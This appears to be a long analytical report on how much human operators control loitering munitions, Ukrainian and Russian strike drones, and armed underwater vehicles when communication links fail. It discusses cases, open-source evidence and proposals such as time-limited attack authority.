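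The Harop's operator can check for a nearby block of flats before she attacks, if she has a clear picture. But the camera also lets her attack many more kinds of target. In 2016, according to a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry, Azerbaijani forces used a Harop to attack a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers, killing seven people. The claim comes from one side in the conflict, and the volunteers may have been a lawful target. A Harpy could not have attacked an ordinary bus, because it needs a radar signal to follow. Having an operator reduces some risks to civilians, but the wider choice of targets also brings the weapon into situations where civilians are more common.

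### A study of 24 loitering munitions

Harpy and Harop are two of 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts examined to find out how automation has changed human control. At least 16 states have acquired weapons in the sample. Three target radars, eight are mainly for use against armoured vehicles, and 13 mainly against people.

The researchers compiled the catalogue from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry publications, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media. Where they could, they recorded each weapon's range, endurance, sensors and targets, and how much its operator is supposed to do. They added case studies of three wars in which armed forces had used loitering munitions: the civil war in Libya, the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the war in Ukraine.

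Manufacturers advertise most of the weapons as keeping a human in the loop. The operator watches through a two-way link, authorises each strike and can stop it if conditions change. Stopping a strike is called a "wave-off" on the Switchblade 300, a 2.5 kg American munition that a soldier can carry in a backpack. Bode and Watts accept that such weapons do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons. They found references to artificial intelligence in only two of the 24, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

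They worry mainly that operators may formally approve strikes they understand less well. They argue that sensor-based targeting on mobile weapons with growing range and endurance appears to have made it harder to predict where, when and against whom a weapon will use force.

The argument about time and area is sound, but the trend towards longer range is less clear than it implies. The Harpy NG has greater range and endurance than the Harpy, but many other newer munitions are much smaller because armies wanted something infantry could carry. The Green Dragon, a small relative of the Harop that IAI showed in 2016, flies for about 90 minutes, and the Switchblade 300 has a range of about 10 km. For these weapons, the greater danger may be that soldiers use them against people in towns, another concern that Bode and Watts raise.

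Open sources also limit what the study can establish. The researchers did not use the weapons or watch any tests, and they warn that public descriptions of autonomy can be vague or contradictory. For example, IAI says that an operator controls the Harop, and the catalogue lists only cameras among its sensors, but some analysts quoted in the same entry say it homes on radar signals with no human intervention. Bode and Watts also note that it is unclear whether any force has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode, despite its reputation as an autonomous weapon.

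Watts explained to the UK Parliament in 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike, so they cannot tell whether a weapon acted autonomously. The wreckage may look the same whether a person or a computer chose the target. A brochure can describe a weapon's capabilities, but an army's rules for its operators are usually secret.

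The best-known dispute concerns the Kargu-2 in Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that users had programmed these munitions to attack without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this. The panel's report describes how the weapons were programmed, but does not by itself establish that one chose a human target and killed anyone while disconnected. Logs from the weapon or the control station might show whether this happened, but an army has little reason to publish them.

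Watts suggests that governments could at least explain how operators and weapons are meant to work together. The United States has done this at the United Nations for a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. A similar account of the Harpy or Harop would give investigators something to compare with the evidence from a particular strike, though it would not prove what happened.

### The ALMA test in Sweden

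Human operators still use the cameras on most loitering munitions, but a Swedish test in January 2026 brought such weapons closer to working like the Harpy. For the test, part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, BAE Systems Bofors supplied a low-cost munition and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied its target-recognition software.

Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds and detected and located several possible targets. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set the parameters beforehand and pressed a button to start, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) notes that the drone also relied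 on a human-drawn map.

The drone therefore had considerable freedom to select which vehicle to attack, within limits people had set on where it could search and which targets it should prefer. By the definition used throughout this subject, it was selecting its own target, even though people had ruled out most possible targets in advance. A Harpy works within the same kind of limits when planners give it a search area and a set of frequencies.

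The short mission was much easier to supervise than a long one. Nine hours is 162 times as long as the drone's 200-second search, though surprises are unlikely on an empty test range over either period. After the search, less than about 120 seconds remained for the flight to the target and the attack. The operator in the earlier bus example needed 99 seconds to intervene, so even with a perfect link she would have had at most about 20 seconds to spare. A pilot who was already watching closely could have reacted faster.

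Ranking targets is a narrower skill than deciding whether to attack at all. Ranking an engineering vehicle above a car is useful, but the same software would also rank an ambulance or a tractor first if nothing else were in view. A safe weapon needs a threshold below which it attacks nothing, and testers learn little about how well that threshold works when the right target is present.

Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* promotes the drone's ability to operate without continuous radio links. That ability is valuable when an enemy jams the links, as both sides do in Ukraine, but jamming could also cut off the standby pilot. The test combined autonomous target selection with a human safeguard that might be missing in the conditions Scaleout designed the software for. Tom's Hardware reports that no official order for the weapon has followed yet, so ALMA remains a demonstration.

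In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout weakened and then cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala. The computer went on analysing images and recorded its detections. When the connection returned, it first signalled that it was still working, then sent its critical alerts, and sent less urgent data later. This could help the operator of a reusable surveillance drone learn what it detected while the link was down, but a munition that dives into its target destroys any record it has not sent before impact.

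## Long-range strike drones in the war in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, drones often lose contact with their operators before they strike. Both armies jam radio signals near likely targets and send cheap attack drones far beyond the range of a direct radio link. Engineers have responded by automating parts of the operator's job on board the drone, sometimes including the choice of target.

### Which jobs moved to the drone

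A drone that steers by GPS gets lost when an enemy jams the signal. Software can instead guide the drone to a destination that a person has chosen, comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite maps, much as early Tomahawk missiles used terrain maps. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that some drones navigate this way, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

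If the link fails during the final approach, the operator can no longer steer. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a function that crews call target lock. The operator marks an object on her screen, and the drone keeps following it if the signal fails. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that drones fly without the link in the last seconds of flight. Russian forces intercepted video from a small Ukrainian drone that, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, continued towards its target after losing the signal.

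Newer software also recognises vehicles in the picture and points them out to the operator. The same software can choose a target without her if its users let it attack what it recognises.

Jamming is only part of the reason for these changes. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps estimates that electronic warfare makes up about 10 per cent of the effort to stop drones. Other methods include nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns. He says AI also helps with navigation and identification, and lets a crew launch several drones at once. Launching several at once is attractive to an army short of people, but the supervision experiments showed that an operator with several drones has less attention for each.

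What the operator knows at impact depends on what the drone does without her.

| What the drone does without a link | Who chose the object it hits | What the operator knows at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Flies to preset coordinates | A planner, before launch | What the place looked like in the planner's last picture, which may be hours or days old |
| Keeps tracking a target that the operator marked | The operator, usually seconds before impact | What the target was, and who was visible near it, when contact ended |
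| Searches for a target that nobody marked | The software, within limits that people set | The search area and the permitted types of target, but not which object the drone is about to hit |

A Reaper that loses its link follows a stored route and holds its fire, but many of these single-use drones continue the attack. The Israeli Harpy has long been able to search for targets without a link, but it looks for radar signals that few civilian objects give off. A drone that searches with a camera has to tell an army lorry from a civilian one.

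### The Hornet in its last seconds

The Hornet is a small American-made drone that Ukrainian units use against Russian supply lorries. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, it costs about $5,000 and carries a terminal for Starlink satellite internet. The Azov officer says the basic version flies up to 50 km and that Ukrainian units have modified theirs to fly up to 250 km. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on media reports and Russian studies of wreckage, says Hornets have struck up to 160 km behind the front.

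Starlink lets an operator watch much more of the flight. Hornets usually fly no higher than 200 m. The horizon formula given earlier puts the limit of direct contact at about 71 km for a station with a 10 m antenna and no relay, so more than half of a 160 km flight would be unsupervised. With a satellite link, the operator can watch the road from a control room far from the launch site.

The link may still fail during the attack. Zhluktenko says steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes interrupt the Starlink connection because the antenna loses the satellite. This can happen without jamming and at any distance from the operator.

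Shumlianskyi says the Hornet's cameras can lock on to a target from an average of 300 to 500 m. At its top diving speed of 200 km/h, the drone covers 300 m in about 5 seconds and 500 m in 9. At its cruising speed of 100 km/h, it would take 18 seconds to cover 500 m. The operator may therefore have no contact for the last 5 to 18 seconds.

With a perfect link, an operator already watching the target might need two seconds to react and get a command through, so she could call off the attack until two seconds before impact. If the link fails at the moment of lock, she loses between 3 and 16 seconds in which she could have intervened. That time would not have helped the operator in the earlier bus example, who needed 95 seconds, but it could matter if somebody stepped out from behind the lorry, since a person can walk 7 m in 5 seconds and 25 m in 18.

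Azov sometimes uses one drone to watch the target while another attacks. If the attacking drone loses its link in the dive, the operator may still see the scene through the other. That could help her judge the result and avoid repeating a mistake, but she could not stop the strike already under way.

Accounts differ on whether the Hornet or its operator chooses the targets. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says the drone can select a target by itself without a connection to the pilot. Shumlianskyi says the operator receives prompts about what the drone has detected and decides which target to engage.

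The Azov officer's account is consistent with both. He says the drone can recognise and attack a target on its own, but that his corps' policy leaves the decision to the operator. He also says that a person "usually" makes the final decision, which is less strict than the policy he describes. Whether the Hornet works as an autonomous weapon may therefore depend on the unit's rules and on when the link fails.

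Suppose a unit sends a Hornet to hunt fuel tankers along a stretch of road. If the operator marks a tanker and then loses contact, the drone pursues the tanker she chose. If she loses contact before marking one and the drone attacks the first tanker it recognises, people have chosen only the road and the type of vehicle. That choice is too broad to count as a specific target group under the Pentagon's definition, and the tanker may be carrying fuel for a hospital.

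Outsiders have little chance of checking which of these happened. Shumlianskyi describes cases where a Hornet switched targets from a vehicle to infantry, but an operator could have ordered the change. In Dominican Republic Post's *Attacks will be fully autonomous* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, the defence researcher Marina Miron describes the same problem with software that proposes targets to commanders. Both sides say a person makes the decision, but she says it is impossible to find out how far that is true.

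### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled close to them in lorries. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that one base was in Irkutsk, 4,300 km from Ukraine, and another was in the Murmansk region, 1,800 km from Ukraine. Remote pilots in Ukraine launched the drones simultaneously.

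In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attack, the drones needed only enough range to fly from a lorry to a nearby airfield, while the people launching them were thousands of kilometres away. Over 4,300 km of cable, distance adds only about 0.02 seconds of signal delay.

Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. If that is correct, the operators still knew a good deal about the situation at impact, because planners had chosen the airfields in advance, bombers are clearly military objects, and the flights were short. An aircraft could have moved since the last picture, but a civilian bus was much less likely to drive into the scene than on a public road.

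It is hard to establish how much the AI contributed. The Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) the day after the attack. According to a Business Insider summary quoted by the institute, the report found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. This does not confirm Ukraine's claim, but it does not contradict it either, because one carefully prepared operation can use a technology that most units lack.

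Ukraine also said the attack hit 41 aircraft. American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate that week of up to 20 hit, about 10 of them destroyed. Both totals include aircraft that were damaged but not destroyed, so that distinction alone does not explain the gap. Satellite photographs can help establish how many aircraft burned, but not whether a pilot or software guided a drone in its last seconds.

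### The V2U and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian officials say that Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, can recognise and select targets without an operator. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart in June 2025 and found a small Nvidia computer inside. Russia had been using the V2U in combat since February 2025.

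The V2U's onboard computer could analyse images, but similar hardware can also match terrain with a map or follow a target that an operator has marked, so investigators cannot tell from the computer alone what the software did in a particular strike. To establish that the drone chose its own target, they would need its software and evidence that nobody was controlling it.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials and forensic experts reported that the Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also reported that the group of about six drones that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. Investigators read the unencrypted software and found which types of object it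 could recognise and attack.

This is stronger evidence than the V2U's computer alone. A drone that transmits nothing could still be receiving commands, but not if it has no antenna. However, most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian examiners. The reporters saw two other recovered drones, and the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographed computers were its products.

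People appear to have chosen the petrol station before launch and left the software to pick a part of it to hit, probably a propane tank. At impact, the operators would have known which site they had sent the drone to attack, but not which object it had selected or who was nearby.

Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear a block of flats on the way to its target, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths therefore resulted from a flying error rather than from mistaking one object for another. Shumlianskyi mentions similar failures with the Hornet, which has missed when its automatic guidance failed to account for small obstacles. A pilot with live video might have seen the flats in time, but people had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city.

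The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Kateryna Bondar, of the American research centre CSIS, called the deaths the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Ukrainian drones had already killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

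iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře* describes an operation two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front, then switched to a mode in which AI searched for targets and struck them. The flight took about ten minutes. By the time a drone strikes in that mode, its operator may know as little about the target as if she had sent it 200 km.

These reports conflict with Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which relied on more than a dozen interviews. They are also hard to reconcile with Zhluktenko's statement that every system now on the battlefield keeps a person substantially involved. Part of the disagreement may be about whether to count tests and small trials. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a system in occupied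 Crimea that selected targets independently. Ordinary units might still be using target lock.

### Starlink as a control link

An operator who supervises a drone through a commercial satellite network can lose contact with it because of the company's decisions as well as the enemy's actions. In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones carrying explosives lost their Starlink connection as they approached the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast, and that the boats washed ashore harmlessly.

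Musk said that SpaceX had not switched anything off, that coverage had never been active there, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol. Isaacson then corrected his own account, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that the service already reached Crimea. In that version, the planners had sent the boats beyond the area where they could control them. In both versions, the company's decision about coverage stopped the attack.

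Russia later used Starlink as well. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia stepped up its air attacks behind the front line in January 2026, mostly after its developers began adding terminals to drones at scale. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. The Kyiv Independent also dates the block to early February and says it worked by requiring users to register their terminals through a Ukrainian government app.

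A Ukrainian commander told The Kyiv Independent that Russian forces briefly lost all command when the service stopped. He had an interest in stressing the effect, but the Institute for the Study of War also judged that the block was reducing Russia's ability to attack Ukrainian supply routes. According to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian official named Ihnat said Russia had recruited people to register terminals in Ukrainian names, but that it was hard to judge how well such methods worked.

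Cutting a drone's satellite link stops its attack only if the drone needs its operator. The drone boats off Crimea did, so they drifted ashore when they lost Starlink. If they had carried software that kept searching for ships, they could have continued the attack unsupervised. A company that blocks an army's access to its satellite service may therefore stop some models of drone while others keep attacking without supervision.

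Many operators can also lose contact at once if they rely on a single provider. On 24 July 2025, a technical fault interrupted Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander reported that the service was down along the entire front. The Azov officer says his corps uses other links too. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Fire Point Builds Starlink-Free Strike Technology to Reduce Foreign Dependence* describes a Ukrainian manufacturer's work on long-range weapons that do not need Starlink. A backup link helps most if it uses different satellites and a different company.

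### Shahed-type drones with cameras and links

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone, and Russia builds its own versions under the name Geran. The basic propeller-driven model flies to preset coordinates at roughly 180 km/h, so a 1,000 km flight takes about 5.6 hours, as in the opening example. It has no camera or data link, so its operators learn nothing about the target during the flight. Some newer Geran models work quite differently.

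On 24 January 2026, Shahed drones flew towards helicopters near Kropyvnytskyi, in central Ukraine. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio technology, saw signs that the drones combined automatic target acquisition with manual steering by live video. He found no relay drones and concluded that the operators were using Starlink. ECOticias, which reports his analysis, says outsiders could not confirm it.

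After the Starlink block, Russia turned to relays. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes drones that pass video and commands to one another over a mesh network, in which a signal can take several routes. The chain starts at ground stations near the front or the border and continues from drone to drone into Ukraine. In late September, Russian forces released footage of a strike on a business centre in Kyiv. According to Beskrestnov, a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while another jet drone circled nearly 3 km above, relaying the signal and filming.

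If he is right, the relay solved the problem a distant Harop has when it dives below the operator's horizon, because a relay overhead can keep the attacking drone in view until impact. Delay would still matter, since a jet drone flying at, say, 500 km/h covers about 140 m in one second. If the enemy shot down a relay and the signal had no other route, the drone would have to follow whatever instructions it had stored.

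The operator of this Geran may have known more about her target at impact than a Hornet operator whose link fails during the dive, but the target was still an office building in a capital city. Live video can help an operator avoid civilians, but it can also help an operator hit a civilian building more precisely.

The evidence that Gerans choose their own targets is weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to a Ukrainian general, a small Nvidia computer handled object recognition in an upgraded model, the MS001. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, published on 1 November 2026, Beskrestnov lists the V2U, the Molniya, the Lancet and some Gerans among drones that can recognise objects without an operator. He says such a system could, for example, find a railway line, follow it to a train and aim at the locomotive.

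Beskrestnov advises the Ukrainian president and has seen many captured parts, so his account deserves attention, but it describes a capability rather than a particular long-range strike. It is unconfirmed how many Gerans carry such software, whether Russian crews let it make the final choice, and how often it is wrong. Little can be inferred about supervision from the name "Shahed", because one drone may fly to coordinates with no view of the target while another sends live video to a pilot.

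### Does finishing the attack keep control intact?

Losing the link may seem to change little if a person has already chosen the target. Wood and colleagues describe autonomy after link loss as a fail-safe that lets people plan for lost communications in a way that fits the mission and the law. They expect the problems with such systems to be generally limited to reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes. On this view, a drone that follows a marked lorry after the signal fails is carrying out a human decision, much as a shell does after a gun crew fires it.

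But that lorry's surroundings can change after the operator chooses it. She may have marked it on an empty road, and it could be beside a crowded bus by the time the drone arrives. The software can track the lorry perfectly and still carry out an attack that she would have stopped, so making it more reliable would not solve this problem.

How serious it is depends mainly on how long the drone continues without contact.

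| Time without contact | Distance a person can walk | Distance a lorry can drive at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7 m | 83 m |
| 1 minute | 84 m | 1 km |
| 100 minutes | 8.4 km | 100 km |

The comparison with a shell is fair for a Hornet five seconds from impact. It is much weaker after a minute, especially on a busy road. After 100 minutes, the operator can't tell from the picture who is near the target.

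A drone that loses sight of its target may also attack a vehicle that nobody chose. For example, the lorry could pass behind trees and the drone could lock on to a similar one coming out. A force could reduce both risks by allowing the drone to continue only for a short, fixed time and only while it has tracked the same object without a break.

Some designers make the weapon abort its attack if it loses contact with the operator. UNIAN reports that the Blaze, a Latvian drone that intercepts other aircraft, destroys itself if its link fails, and that a person confirms each engagement. If a ground-attack drone followed the same rule, an enemy could make it destroy itself by jamming its link. Armies built target lock so that drones could continue their attacks despite jamming.

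In September 2026, a Ukrainian specialist warned in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that if a drone had to fly 200 km on its own, a system error on the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. At the Hornet's cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h, that flight would take between 100 minutes and two hours, and nobody could correct the error without a link.

The specialist suggested instead that an operator guide the drone to the target area, where it could search for the target itself if contact failed. This would remove most of the unsupervised distance and keep the search area small. The software would still choose the object, so the operator would have less control than by marking a target before the link fails.

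Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says in the same article that a human should make the final decision. She also says the company's system can recognise a target and make its final approach after a long loss of communication. A person cannot approve an attack through a failed link, so in that case "human in the loop" can only mean that someone made the decision earlier. How long ago they made it then matters as much as the fact that a person made it.

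Later reports suggest that close supervision and onboard search are both extending to longer ranges. In October, Moroziuk described operators watching a strike on Kyiv through relays, and in November, Beskrestnov gave the example of a drone finding a target along a railway that nobody had marked. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. Working relays reduce the need to remove the operator, but they are hardest to maintain over well-defended territory. A drone following railway tracks there without supervision might correctly recognise a locomotive but fail to detect that it is pulling passenger carriages.

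## Armed underwater vehicles

Navies are buying uncrewed submarines that can stay at sea for weeks or months, much longer than any drone or missile described so far. Their operators may hear nothing from them for days. The relays that let a Russian crew watch a strike on Kyiv would not work for a weapon 100 m underwater. These submarines are valuable because they are hard to detect, but almost every way of contacting them makes detection more likely.

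### Why radio fails and what sound can carry

Salt water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A signal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength over a distance called the skin depth, and falls by the same proportion again over each further skin depth. In sea water, the skin depth is roughly

δ ≈ 250 ÷ √f

where δ is in metres and f is the frequency in hertz. At 100 MHz, which FM radio stations use, it is 2.5 cm. At 20 kHz it is about 1.8 m.

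*Underwater and Air-Water Wireless Communication* (2022) puts the typical underwater range of radio at less than 10 m. Very low frequency signals from land reach deeper, to about 20 m according to *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021), but they carry only text, at a low rate. They also need enormous transmitting antennas, so a submerged vehicle can receive them but cannot reply. An operator could send an abort command this way, but she would have no current information about what she was stopping.

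Sound travels much further through water than light or radio waves do. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) reports that low-frequency sound can carry data for tens or even hundreds of kilometres, at tens to hundreds of bits per second. At 100 bits per second, a 200-bit message with a contact's bearing, speed and probable type takes two seconds to send, while a 50-kilobyte photograph takes about 67 minutes. The vehicle could quickly send a request for permission to attack, but it could not send the operator much evidence for judging that request.

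Sound is also slow. It travels at about 1,500 m per second in water, so over 10 km the one-way delay is

10,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 6.7 seconds

A question and its answer take at least 13.3 seconds. *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (2018) describes delays of this order as undesirable for real-time control. They would still leave time to stop some attacks, since a torpedo travelling at 45 knots takes about three and a half minutes to cover 5 km. However, the torpedo would have to detect the abort command over its own noise.

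The gaps between a vehicle's contacts with its operator are a much larger problem than the 6.7-second delay. If the vehicle reports once a day, the operator's information can be 24 hours old. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in that time, so day-old information about ships' positions is nearly useless.

Sound signals can also fail completely. *Disruption Tolerant Networks for Underwater Communications* (2019) describes how busy shipping and snapping shrimp interfere with them in the waters around Singapore. A vehicle 2,000 km away is far beyond the range of any acoustic modem in port. A buoy or ship could relay its messages to a satellite, but somebody would have to place the relay within range, and an enemy who found it would know roughly where to search for the vehicle.

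A vehicle can get a fast link by surfacing, raising a mast or floating an antenna on a cable. It can then communicate by satellite, as a drone does, and even send video. But radar can detect the mast, an aircraft crew may see its wake, and enemy receivers can pick up the transmission. Short messages reduce the risk but also limit what the operator learns.

### Orca and Ghost Shark

Boeing developed the US Navy's Orca from an earlier vehicle, Echo Voyager, which it says has a range of 6,500 nautical miles. At 3 knots, a plausible cruising speed, that distance would take about 90 days. Echo Voyager recharges its batteries with a diesel generator, which needs air, so it has to come up every few days. If Orca does the same, its operators could contact it then at little extra risk.

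In 2022, the audit agency GAO found that the Orca programme was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64 per cent, over its original cost estimate. Boeing delivered the first vehicle, for testing, in December 2023. In October 2026, the article *Mürettebatsız yeni silah 'hayalet köpekbalığı' sahaya iniyor* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü still listed Orca among the autonomous submarines that countries were developing.

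Australia's Ghost Shark, which Anduril builds, has moved faster. In September 2025 the government signed a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract for "dozens" of vehicles. Army Recognition's *Australian Navy fields Ghost Shark XL AUV* reports that the defence department confirmed deliveries to the navy in April 2026. The vehicle was in steady production by May, according to SLDinfo's *Ghost Shark and the Strategic Opportunity* (2026).

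Australia keeps Ghost Shark's range secret. When pressed for a figure in the Australian Department of Defence's *Television Interview, Nine* (2025), the defence minister, Richard Marles, said it goes "a really, really long way". Defense Daily reports that it is designed to operate for "months at a time". An endurance of 10 days also appears in coverage of Ghost Shark, but The Drive's *This Is Australia's New 'Ghost Shark' Unmanned Combat Submarine* gives that figure for Dive-LD, a smaller vehicle that Anduril used as a test bed.

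The Navy planned Orca mainly to lay mines. Australia announced Ghost Shark's payloads on 19 October 2026. CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial drones, sea mines* lists up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and Altius aerial drones for reconnaissance and strike. Sözcü says the drones can carry up to 4 kg of explosive.

Australian officials have said much more about these weapons than about who would authorise their use. In *Press Conference, Sydney* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025), a journalist asked whether Ghost Shark could destroy submarines, and Marles replied that people should read the words "intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike" to "the fullest extent". Seven weeks later, in *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025), the head of the navy stressed that Ghost Shark could operate undetected for long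 periods. Neither man explained on those occasions how a person would approve an attack.

The choice of payload greatly affects supervision. An operator could order an Altius launch while Ghost Shark has a mast above the water, and the drones could then use ordinary radio. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video of the vehicle with two deployable masts and a 12-tube launcher. If one mast carried an antenna 2 m above the water, it could reach a drone flying at 300 m from about 77 km away, by the horizon formula given earlier. A satellite link could connect Ghost Shark to the operator, but the vehicle would have to run the risk of staying near the surface.

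A person can approve the laying of a mine but usually not its detonation. Militarnyi's *Australia’s Ghost Shark Underwater Drone to Carry Asteria Smart Mines* (2026) identifies the drone's mines as Asteria smart mines. "Smart" generally means that a mine's sensors and software can distinguish one kind of ship from another. Ghost Shark could lay 12 of these mines, sail home and regain full contact with its operators, while the mines remained in place, ready to explode if they detected the kind of ship they were set to target.

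### What the US Navy proposed with CLAWS

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research ran CLAWS, a research programme to give large underwater vehicles more autonomy and possibly weapons. The Navy's budget documents for 2021 described a system that would secretly extend these vehicles' reach and add "kinetic effects" to their missions. The Pentagon uses this term for physical attacks, such as firing a torpedo.

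Press reports at the time presented CLAWS as a robot submarine that could kill without human control. The budget language allows that reading, but it also fits a vehicle that finds a target by itself, raises a mast and waits for permission to fire. The document was written to justify spending and does not specify who would decide to fire.

The fate of CLAWS is not publicly clear. The Navy may have moved the software into Orca or a classified programme, or it may have dropped the weapons and kept the navigation. CLAWS is therefore evidence that the Navy was interested in armed underwater autonomy by 2020, but not that it has such a weapon in service.

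### CAPTOR, a torpedo left to wait

The US Navy had an autonomous underwater weapon during the Cold War, a mine called CAPTOR that entered service at the end of the 1970s. Military Periscope describes it as a capsule holding a Mk 46 torpedo, a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures, which are the characteristic sounds of particular vessels. Aircraft or submarines laid the mines in a line across deep water that enemy submarines might cross.

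The weapon worked in stages:

1. The anchor sank to the seabed, and the capsule floated above it at a preset depth.
2. An arming delay kept the weapon inactive for a time.
3. The mine listened. VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine*, from a group for US Navy patrol squadron veterans, says it ignored surface craft and the signatures of friendly submarines.
4. When it classified a sound as a hostile submarine, the torpedo swam out and attacked.

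The Federation of American Scientists' *Propelled Warhead*, a training slide that covers CAPTOR, describes how mines of this kind detect targets by listening, then send out sound pulses to locate them precisely. A submarine's crew might hear the pulses but would have little time to react, because a 45-knot torpedo covers 1 km in about 43 seconds.

CAPTOR fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon well, because people chose the place and the type of target, and the mine selected which submarine to attack. Like the Harpy, it waited for a signal that few civilian objects give off. But a Harpy waits for up to nine hours, while a mine can wait for months as its stored signatures get older. A friendly submarine with a damaged propeller, for example, may no longer match its stored signature.

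Armed underwater vehicles differ from the CAPTOR mine mainly because they move. A minefield stays in place, so a navy can record its position and keep its own submarines away. A vehicle that patrols for weeks can drift outside its area through a navigation error, since GPS does not work under water. But unlike an anchored mine, it can come up for new orders.

### Keeping a person involved

Scheduled contact is documented for other underwater craft. Crewed submarines receive broadcasts from headquarters at agreed times. Uncrewed ocean gliders, which researchers use to measure the sea, surface every few hours to report by satellite and collect new instructions. Navies have not published similar schedules for armed vehicles, and have good reason not to, because an enemy who knew the times could watch for a vehicle to raise its mast. Varying the times within an agreed period would make it harder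 to detect.

A Reaper that receives no signal for a short time treats its link as lost and flies a stored route home. A submerged vehicle receives no signal for most of its mission, so it needs a schedule and a clock to determine when silence has lasted too long.

That clock could also control the vehicle's weapons. Under a system of expiring authority, the vehicle could attack only for a set time after its last valid order, and would then go back to watching. This is a proposal for armed underwater vehicles, but parts of it already exist in mines. Many modern types can disarm themselves after a preset period, and a 1907 treaty requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after their user loses control of them.

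The hard part is choosing how long the authority should last. In a hypothetical example, a vehicle tries to make contact once a day for 30 days, and each attempt has an independent 90 per cent chance of success.

| Authority lasts | Missed contacts in a row before it expires | Chance that it expires at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 96% |
| 48 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 72 hours | 3 | 2.5% |

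A navy that wants its vehicle ready to fight would choose 72 hours, but the vehicle could then attack on a three-day-old approval. Real failures would also tend to cluster, because a storm or an enemy patrol could keep the vehicle submerged for several days. A 72-hour authority would therefore probably expire more often than the table shows.

An enemy could try to exploit the system by patrolling so heavily that the vehicle never raises its mast. This resembles jamming the last 60 km of a strike drone's flight to make it turn back. But the side that launched the vehicle loses less, because the vehicle can stay hidden and repeat its request the next day instead of abandoning its mission.

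A time limit on an uncrewed vehicle's authority to attack would help most when a war ends. On 4 May 1945, Admiral Dönitz ordered German submarines to stop attacking. Three days later, U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland, and its commander said afterwards that he had not received the order. An uncrewed vehicle with a 24-hour limit would have stopped attacking without receiving the order.

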